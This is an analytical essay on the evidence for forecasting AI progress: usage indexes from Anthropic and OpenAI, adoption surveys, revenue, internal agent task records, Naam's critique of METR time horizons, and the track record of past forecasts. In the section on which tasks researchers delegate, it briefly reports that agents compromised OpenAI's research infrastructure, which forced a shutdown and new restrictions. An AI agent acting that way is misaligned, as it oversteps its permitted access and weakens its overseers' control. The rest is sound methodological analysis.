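Suppose 2% of conversations are about legal research, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of them but also mislabels 2% of all other conversations as legal research. The reported share would be 3.8%, nearly twice the true share. If legal research then doubled to 4% of conversations, the reported share would rise to 5.5%, an increase of only about 47%. This distortion is greatest for rare tasks, and a new ability would probably first appear as a rare task.

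Replacing the classifier can also look like a change in user behaviour. Anthropic separates automation, where the user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, where the user works through it with Claude. In the August 2025 sample, a new Claude model labelled 49% of conversations as automation, while the model used for the previous edition labelled 45%. Appel and colleagues still found a clear rise in automation with the older model, but they could tell only because they ran both.

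### The 2026 editions

In June, Anthropic (2026) replaced its week-long samples with continuous sampling. The choice of week had affected the results. Personal use makes up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. People asked about tax eight times as often on the day before the US tax deadline as on an average day in May. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between the samples of November 2025 and February 2026, partly because some students were on holiday.

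The June edition also sorts conversations by what Claude produced. The most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Work in better-paid occupations uses more computation. Conversations about the best-paid third of occupations took about twice as many tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, as those about the worst-paid third. The pattern is loose, however, as conversations about pharmacists' tasks use a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

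The finding about autonomy is the most useful one for a forecaster because it separates the effect of the model from that of the product. Anthropic uses a five-point scale to rate how much Claude decides for itself. The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in its chat and Cowork products. Claude Code runs more often on the strongest models, but the difference is still 0.26 points when the comparison is limited to the middle-tier Sonnet models. The median chat user goes through 13 rounds with Claude to get a blog post, while the median Claude Code user writes a single prompt. Customers moving from chat to Claude Code would therefore raise measured autonomy even if no model had improved.

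New features also change the usage data. The share of conversations that involved searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% in 2025 after Anthropic added web search. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, which the classifier counts as separate tasks.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 between November 2025 and February 2026, so this period is a fair test of whether the index follows capability. On Claude.ai, the average US wage for the kind of work people brought to Claude fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, and the schooling needed to understand their prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. The share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed at about 49%. The declines occurred because casual users arrived with questions about sports results and the weather, while programmers moved to Claude Code. Anyone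 who treated these figures as a measure of capability would have wrongly concluded that progress had stalled or reversed.

### Why adoption rates differ so much

OpenAI publishes a comparable series for ChatGPT, *Signals individual data*. The October 2026 update covers messages from individual accounts up to September. The series leaves out enterprise customers and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, so it probably understates business and technical use.

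OpenAI's notes to the first version describe a method similar to Anthropic's. Classifiers sort 100,000 messages a month, and OpenAI adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can learn much about any single message. If a topic makes up 10% of messages, its estimated share has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points before OpenAI adds the noise. For a US state with 1,000 messages in the sample, the error is about one point, which is enough to hide most monthly changes.

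OpenAI publishes country data only as ranks. It reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in the second quarter of 2026, but readers can't tell from a rank whether use there grew by 5% or by 50%.

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) uses Microsoft's own data to estimate what share of people use AI in 147 countries and regions. Microsoft counts people instead of messages, so someone who runs agents all day and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes each count as one user.

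All three companies work from private logs that outsiders can't check. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, therefore repeated the analysis with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people given free access to ChatGPT. They kept 1.67 million distinct English chats, judged 47% of them relevant to work, and matched those to O*NET tasks. Like Anthropic, they found heavy use in computing and little in legal services, but the arts rank first in their index, while computing ranks first in Anthropic's. Only 0.4% of occupations showed use in at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with 4% in an early Anthropic study. WildChat's different users, partly older models or smaller number of conversations could each explain that difference.

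Results from surveys of workers and firms differ even more. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 Gallup poll in which 40% of US employees said they used AI at work. Somerstep and colleagues cite Stanford University's AI Index, in which 78% of organisations reported using AI. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers firms' activity in the previous two weeks, and in the summer of 2025 just under 10% of firms said they had used AI to produce goods or services.

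| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index, 2025 | Organisations that report any use of AI | 78% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Jobs with Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks | 49% |
| Gallup, 2025 | US employees who say they use AI at work | 40% |
| US Census Bureau, summer 2025 | US firms that used AI in production in the past two weeks | Just under 10% |
| Somerstep and colleagues | Occupations with ChatGPT use in at least three quarters of their tasks | 0.4% |

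These results can all be right. Suppose an economy has one firm of 1,000 people and 99 firms of ten people each. If only the large firm uses AI, 1% of firms have adopted it, but about half of all workers have an employer that has. A survey of "any use" will count the large firm even if only one department is experimenting with a chatbot, while a survey of use in production in the past two weeks may not. Employees can also use AI without telling their employer, and Somerstep and colleagues note that people under-report their AI use in surveys. A forecast that "half of companies will use AI by 2028" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies which survey will be used to measure adoption.

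### From use to capability

Repeated, paid use is good evidence that somebody finds a task worth delegating. It gives a lower bound on capability, but an uncertain one, because a conversation about a task may be an experiment or heavily supervised work, as Somerstep and colleagues point out. Usage logs give no upper bound, because people soon stop asking for things that fail, and tasks that nobody has tried leave no records.

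Suppose a model can do 60 of the 100 tasks in an occupation. Workers have tried it on 40 tasks, found that it did 30 of them well, and kept delegating those. The logs will show 30 tasks with a high success rate. They will contain few records of the ten failures and none of the 30 other tasks that the model could do but nobody gave it.

The success rate also depends partly on who is using Claude. In the March data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations more often than newer users, by about 4 percentage points after Anthropic adjusted for task, model, country and purpose. They may have learned to use Claude better. But people who gave up on Claude are not in the sample, so the longer-term users may instead be those for whom it worked from the start.

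A low share of use is equally hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 34% of researchers' Claude sessions, compared with an estimated 28% of their working time. The scientists in an accompanying survey considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than data analysis. A low share of sessions spent on ideas could mean that Claude's ideas are poor or that scientists prefer to have their own, and only a test of the ideas could distinguish between these explanations.

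Most conversations don't involve the best models, and unreleased models have no customers. In the June data, Opus models, then the strongest class on general sale, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

Even for released models, use lags behind capability. Some of this delay is due to habit. Appel and colleagues point out that electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it, and personal computers took 20 years to spread from early adopters to most US homes. AI is spreading much faster, but firms still have to reorganise their data and procedures. Rules hold back other uses. For instance, a language model could speed up authorising drug refills, but Anthropic has never observed Claude doing it.

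Price seems to affect how businesses use AI less than one might expect. Appel and colleagues found that the tasks businesses run most often through the API tend to cost more than the rarer ones. But their data cover only tasks that someone already thought worth paying for, so they don't measure how much work companies kept away from AI because of its price.

### Capability and use by occupation and country

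Several studies try to measure the gap directly. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compare two figures for each occupation. "Theoretical exposure" comes from 2023 ratings of whether a language model could make a task at least twice as fast. A task scores 1 if the model could do so alone and 0.5 if it would need extra software. "Observed exposure" comes from Claude's logs. A feasible task counts in full if people automate it at work and as half if they only use Claude as a helper. Massenkoff and McCrory weight tasks by the time workers spend on them.

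A job in which people use Claude to automate 40% of the working time, use it as a helper for another 30%, and do the rest without it has an observed exposure of 55%. Across computing and mathematical occupations, observed exposure is 33% and theoretical exposure is 94%.

The scoring explains part of that 61-point gap, because an occupation whose workers used Claude as a helper for every task would get only 50%. The logs also omit everything people do with ChatGPT or Gemini. The theoretical figure is based on judgements about the models of early 2023, not on tests, and those judgements were about speed rather than whether AI could do the task alone.

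Wan and colleagues updated the capability estimates to better reflect current models. They had a language model simulate a worker using a chatbot for each O*NET task, and estimated how much time the chatbot would save at each step. In 47% of US occupations, the chatbot would save substantial time on at least half of the tasks. Of the tasks with substantial predicted savings, 79% had little Claude use. Apart from built-in limits such as the lack of a body, the main obstacles were privacy rules and company software that the chatbot couldn't access. These savings are simulated, and nobody has timed real workers to confirm them.

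Somerstep and colleagues tested an AI agent built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, in nearly 5,000 workplace scenarios from nine occupations. It made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right sequence of steps. The share of scenarios with a perfect sequence was still higher than the share whose tasks appeared at least four times in their usage index. But Kimi also generated the scenarios and simulated both the user and the tools. The usage data also came partly from much older models, including GPT-3.5, so a gap between that usage and a 2026 model's ability is unsurprising.

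All three studies find that AI use falls short of capability, which is plausible. The size of the gap is unknown because each study defines capability differently and two of them rely on Claude's logs to measure use.

In spring 2026 Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers generally fell between their occupation's observed exposure and its higher theoretical exposure. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The sample is far from typical, since about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women.

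AI usage may be easier to predict from capability than the reverse. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97% of Claude use was on tasks marked feasible in the 2023 ratings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those tasks included nearly all computing and office work, where most use was likely to occur.

Differences between countries are the clearest evidence that use depends on much besides what the models can do. People in Israel and Nigeria can use much the same Claude models, but Israel's use per working-age person is about 35 times Nigeria's. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of each country's work AI could speed up, given its mix of occupations. Scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. A country that scores 0.10 higher typically has 12 times as much Claude use per person, and the share of its people who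 use AI, by Microsoft's count, is typically 19 percentage points higher.

The mix of occupations can't explain all the variation in the scores, because national income alone explains 77% of it. Rich countries have more office work, but they also have better internet access and more money for subscriptions. A forecaster could therefore see total use grow enormously with no new models, as poorer countries and slower firms catch up.

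### Heavy users

A small group of customers can produce much of the growth in use. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026) ranks business customers each month by how many tokens OpenAI's systems generate for them per active user. Firms in the top 10% had 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many by June.

Suppose all firms have the same number of users, and every firm outside the top 10% matches the typical firm. The top firms' share of all tokens then rises from 22% to 48%. Total use grows by 49% even though use at the other 90% of firms is unchanged, so an average would make it look as if businesses in general were using more.

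The firms are ranked again each month, so the top firms in June may not be the same ones as in January. OpenAI has also changed the definition. In May, OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* compared firms at the 95th percentile with typical firms and found a ratio of 3.5. If 3.5 and 8.3 were plotted on the same chart, part of the jump would come from the new definition.

Usage also varies widely among individuals. OpenAI users at the 95th percentile send six times as many messages as the median user, and 17 times as many about coding, according to LeadDev. In a given week, 95% of OpenAI's own employees use plugins, which connect the AI to other software, compared with 9% of users at typical firms.

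Companies choose which of these numbers to release. OpenAI reports that the number of people in legal departments who use Codex every week grew 108-fold between February and June, but not how many there were in February. The increase could have been from 50 people to 5,400 or from 5,000 to 540,000. Token counts are also a poor measure of work, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a short answer can be worth more than a long one.

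### Revenue and falling prices

Revenue avoids some of these problems. Customers who pay must expect some benefit, companies report revenue under accounting rules, and payments can be counted without a classifier to infer what they were for. But revenue still measures use, and it combines the quantity customers bought with the price they paid.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Multiplying the two figures would imply that customers received about 158 times as much AI, but that assumes each dollar they spent bought 13 times as much.

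The multiplication works only if customers spend all their money on last year's level of capability. Many buy a newer and better model instead, at a price that may not have fallen at all. Let s be the share of this year's spending that goes to the old level, at a thirteenth of the old price, and suppose the rest buys newer models at last year's price per task. Then

growth in tasks = 12.1 × (13 × s + 1 − s)

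| Share spent on last year's capability | Growth in tasks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12-fold |
| 10% | 27-fold |
| 50% | 85-fold |
| 100% | 158-fold |

Anthropic doesn't publish this share. Its customers do seem willing to pay for quality, since API users choose Opus more often for tasks from better-paid jobs. So 158 is the top of a wide range, even under these simple assumptions.

The 13-fold figure is an average over very different cases. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, and using that rate in the same multiplication would give about 1,000. The 13-fold figure also describes prices across the market, and Anthropic's own prices may have fallen more slowly.

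Even a correct count of tasks wouldn't measure capability, because customers may just be buying more of what AI could already do. Some of the growth may also have come from customers who switched from a competitor, which raises Anthropic's revenue but not total AI use. The fall in price is for reaching a score that some model had already reached, so it doesn't measure how far the best model has moved beyond that score.

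Revenue growth can slow while capability progress appears to speed up. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47% in the third, but in October METR judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A forecaster who used revenue as a stand-in for capability would have inferred a sharp slowdown.

Revenue is more useful for forecasting the supply of compute. A developer that earns $17 billion a quarter can rent more chips than one that earns $1.4 billion, and it can also borrow more. The effect on capability comes later, after those chips have trained the next models.

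## Work records from inside AI companies

AI companies also record which jobs their staff hand to AI agents, how long those jobs would take a person, and whether the agents finish them. These records measure capability more directly than revenue does, and they include models that customers can't buy yet. OpenAI published results for its research organisation in September and November 2026, and Google DeepMind has released a similar chart.

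### How OpenAI scored its agents

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. The classifier estimated how long each task would take a human and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and its main chart omitted data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The report counted everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

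The human times are therefore estimates, and nobody was timed doing the tasks. METR also relies on estimates for most of its longest tasks.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rate. Reviewers can easily tell afterwards whether a training run crashed, but they may never find out whether a proposed experiment was a good idea. The scored tasks therefore probably lean towards checkable work, which agents do better.

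In the September report, a task could count as a success even if a researcher had helped. Researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. If agents succeeded on 40% of tasks in that range, they completed fewer than 20% without intervention. But an intervention doesn't always mean that the agent was failing, since a researcher may have changed her mind about what she wanted.

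According to the November report, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Figures from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) show that success also varied widely by type of work.

| Type of work | Completed without help |
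|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents did best at reading something and reporting on it, and worst at building something that other people would rely on. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories that fit this pattern: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. If the classifier missed some of those mistakes, the true rates are lower.

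Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Because the measure is a share of all this work, it isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

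### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the company records to argue that well-known forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the tools that agents use.

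Naam compares these times with what benchmarks imply. He converts each company's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an 80% time horizon and gets roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long as its figure here, and roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long. He estimates that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

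A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the predicted capabilities by about five doublings, or a year and a half if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation from METR's tests would predict. Google's figures cover a single period, so they give no growth rate. Naam attributes the gap to the clear-cut tasks that benchmarks use, and thinks forecasters should now fit their models to the company records instead.

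### The 80% cut-off

Naam's choice of 80% has a large effect. METR's success curve, P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), has two unknowns, so OpenAI's two published rates for a given month are enough to fit it. Placing the tasks at the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
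| 80% success | 12.7 minutes | 16.4 minutes | 19 months |

The same four success rates imply fast progress at 50% and very slow progress at 80%, because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. This flattened the curve, lowering its steepness k from 1.0 to about 0.66. On a flat curve, success improves slowly as tasks get shorter, so only a very short task reaches 80%.

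The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in the data. If October's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time six months, so a worse result would look like faster progress. The 50% horizon would hardly change because it lies within the range of the data, while the 80% horizon is extrapolated from hours down to minutes.

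Naam's estimate should be more stable than this one, because OpenAI's charts cover several ranges of duration. His unadjusted OpenAI figure is below 16 minutes, so the match with the table is a coincidence. His estimate has the same problem at the top of the curve, where a small share of impossible tasks has a large effect.

Some of the tasks that researchers delegate can't succeed, for example because the instructions are too vague or a tool is broken. If that were true of one task in five, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and the unadjusted 80% horizon would be close to zero. The curve then needs a ceiling:

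P = (1 − q) / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where q is the share of impossible tasks. With q at 10%, OpenAI's October rates give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the tasks that are possible. With q at 20%, it is 44 minutes. So this correction could nearly triple the result, but 44 minutes is still only a twelfth of the nine hours or so that the benchmarks imply. Ambiguity alone can't close the gap. Nor is it obvious that forecasters should remove all of it, because working out what a vague request means is part of a researcher's job.

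### Which tasks researchers delegate

METR gives each new model much the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate and change their habits as agents improve. OpenAI warns that part of the rise in agents' success may come from these changes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

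The September report provides some evidence for this. It describes notable growth between January and August in technical help and in monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the November figures. Suppose a team delegates only monitoring (79% success) and code for running finished models (25%). If monitoring grows from a fifth of its tasks to half, the team's overall success rate rises from 36% to 52% even though the agents are no better. OpenAI's headline rates would be affected only if the mix changed in this way among tasks of the same length.

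The opposite effect, which would make measured progress slower than real progress, is at least as plausible. OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. Someone who used to do difficult three-hour tasks herself may now give them to an agent, and each failure lowers the success rate. Naam's finding that the gap is widening depends on this effect being small.

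His comparison, which runs from June to October, also spans a disruption at OpenAI. On 20 July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used to run training, then restored it with significant new restrictions, and teams had to rearrange their work. An agent that lacks permission to do a job will fail at it however capable it is. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the disruption affected the success rates, but these months are a poor basis for estimating a long-term trend.

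OpenAI could remove most of the selection problem by giving each new model the tasks that researchers delegated in March, or by assigning agents a random sample of all research work. Epoch AI did something similar in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which collected tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded models by the standards they apply to human work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average.

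That result supports Naam's view that real work is harder for AI than benchmarks are, but it can't be converted into a time horizon, because a model could earn 65% of the marks on every task without finishing any of them to the required standard.

### Whose hours count

An hour of work means different things in the two sets of figures. METR's testers are new to each project, and an expert who knows the codebase may finish much faster. Naam accepts this and cites an estimate that the expert can be up to ten times faster.

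If the classifier's times are those of an experienced OpenAI researcher, and METR's testers would need ten times as long, then a 16-minute task at OpenAI would take the testers 160 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to 3.3-fold. If the testers would need only three times as long, the gap would be 11-fold.

OpenAI describes the times only as the work a task would require from a human, so it is unclear how much of this correction applies. If the classifier's estimates were for a competent newcomer, none of the correction applies. This is the largest uncertainty in the comparison. OpenAI could reduce it by timing some of its researchers and some outsiders on a sample of the tasks.

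Errors in METR's own timings are too small to explain the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its average times. Including them would lengthen the horizons by 28–47% and widen the gap with the company records.

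These choices changed METR's doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger testers for harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR's trend shows.

### METR's November update

METR published its latest results on 20 November, the same day as Naam's post. According to Faisal, the best models' horizon was about a work week and had been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rule of thumb that Naam uses equates five points with one doubling of the horizon, which would give a similar doubling time of 3.7 months.

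The time horizons clearly conflict with the company records. If the work week refers to METR's usual 50% success rate, METR's horizon is about 40 hours, while the one fitted to OpenAI's records is 2.2 hours, an 18-fold difference. Applying the most generous correction for expertise, a full factor of ten, would reduce the difference to less than twofold.

The growth rates conflict much less. METR's trend predicts that the horizon would grow 3.8-fold from March to October, and the 50% horizon fitted to OpenAI's records grew 2.6-fold. That difference is well within the possible error, because the records give only two rounded rates for each month and the mix of tasks changed. The growth rates conflict mainly at 80% success, where the records are least reliable.

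So Naam is right that a forecaster should not read METR's horizon as the length of job that researchers can safely hand over. His case that progress itself is slow is weaker. A forecaster who applied his proposal at 50% success would start from 2.2 hours in October 2026, double it every five months, and predict a work week by about July 2028. Agents reached that level on METR's tests in 2026, so a forecast based on the company records puts the milestone about two years later. The same method would put a work week at 80% success more than 11 years away, in 2038. But that date depends on the doubling time, and changing one success rate by three points can cut the doubling time from 19 months to six.

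Both sources describe models as weak in judgement. METR's staff rejected every evaluation the models designed, and Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. OpenAI's researchers said agents lack a sense of which experiments are worth running, and complained about "AI slop" that they have to check before using it at scale. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. Some of them had developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, and one said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

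Developers can train models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but a choice of research direction is much harder to check. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If so, a trend from METR's software tasks would overestimate progress on research as a whole, even if it were exactly right about software.

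### How others have used the evidence

Forecasters drew opposite conclusions from the evidence published in November. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who had pointed to exponential growth on METR's tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index. He regards AI as a normal technology and prefers market indicators to the views of people in the industry.

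Only days before Naam's post, the AI Futures Project had moved in the opposite direction, shortening its timelines after METR's study of Anthropic, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. thezvi thinks the chance that AI able to do all AI research without people arrives in 2027 is somewhat below even, lower than the project's estimate. He objects that many people are only now reacting to a pace of development that the companies had been reporting for months.

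The project made its update in response to other evidence, so the update doesn't answer Naam. The group has relied heavily on METR's tests, and Witkin quotes its description of them as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group had acknowledged from the start that times on real work might differ greatly from times on benchmarks, and Naam estimates the size of that difference. To answer the estimate, the group would need to say how many of its forecast hours correspond to one hour of an experienced researcher's work.

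### What spending on agents reveals

OpenAI also reports what its researchers' use of agents would cost at the prices customers pay. The median researcher's use came to more than $600 a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from $7,000 to $11,000 and then to $23,000.

People rarely keep giving work to a tool that wastes their time, so this growth is evidence that researchers find agents useful. It is weaker evidence than a customer's payment, because the researchers don't pay the bill and list prices exceed what the computing costs OpenAI. Spending could also rise without any increase in use if GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, costs more per token than earlier models.

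To measure perceived value more directly, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Infobae reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

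These answers can be turned into a rough estimate of the speedup that researchers perceive. Take the formula that Tadepalli used for Anthropic, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and let U be the factor by which agents multiply a team's progress. A team that would give up 40% of its people to keep its agents, and no more, believes that

U × 0.6^0.55 = 1

so U is about 1.32. The answer about compute gives U × 0.7^0.45 = 1, or about 1.17. The median respondent therefore behaves as if agents raise the team's progress by 17–32%. That is far from the multiples one might imagine from the growth in spending. An outside estimate is similar. *My picture of the present in AI* judged that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast in spring 2026, which under the same formula would raise progress by at most 30%. The survey answers are hypothetical,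 however, and a team can do without colleagues for three months more easily than for three years.

The time that agents spend working is an even weaker measure of results. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to that total as one that spends eight hours on productive work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that the agents' work produces 3.1 times as much science. Researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, but they also had much more compute.

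Falling demand for human help may be a better sign that agents do useful work. Attendance fell in 2026 at sessions where several OpenAI teams helped colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no increase in another channel that would explain the drop.

In July, METR (2026) proposed a way to compare spending with results. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the human is cheaper above it. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 successive reductions.

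The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. The best, Opus 4.8, achieved a gain of about 1.5%, while $10,000 at the human rate would have paid for about 4%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were random noise.

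The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and the models had to improve on a program that people had already optimised heavily. All six models predate GPT-6 Astra. Settling what OpenAI gets for the $2,400 a day it spends would require the same comparison on OpenAI's own research problems, between its current models and its researchers' time.

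## How the forecasts have scored against outcomes

To compare an expert panel with a data-based method fairly, both have to answer the same question on the same date, with the same information. The organiser must also fix the resolution rule beforehand and score a simple baseline alongside the forecasts. An error of ten points is good if a naive rule would have been 40 points off, and poor if the rule would have been two points off. One way to express this is

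skill = 1 − forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse has a negative skill. The baseline is usually either a forecast that today's value will persist (the no-change rule) or an extrapolation of the trend.

### What the XPT participants expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) comes closest to meeting these conditions. Participants made their forecasts just before ChatGPT appeared, and 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four AI results that later happened.

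| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.25. The superforecasters' and experts' scores are similar because the Brier score differs little between small probabilities. At the superforecasters' odds, though, a $1 bet on a gold medal would have returned about $43, compared with about $12 at the experts' odds.

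The superforecasters' disadvantage disappears across the full set of 38 questions, on which they and the experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which isn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either the no-change rule or trend extrapolation. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat extrapolation.

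The mix of questions explains much of this. The tournament also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy, and many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that gives an event no chance gets a perfect score if the event doesn't happen, while a careful forecaster who gave it 3% scores worse.

No AI had won olympiad gold by 2022, so the no-change rule would have given that result a probability of zero and scored a Brier score of 1, worse than either group. The overall ranking is therefore poor evidence that simple rules predict AI better than people do.

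The participants were too optimistic about clean energy, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

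The four AI misses are also weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve after 2022. Anyone who misjudged that pace was likely to get all four wrong.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A later survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked for forecasts only one year ahead. The 421 respondents came mostly from its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for 2025 with what happened.

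| | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
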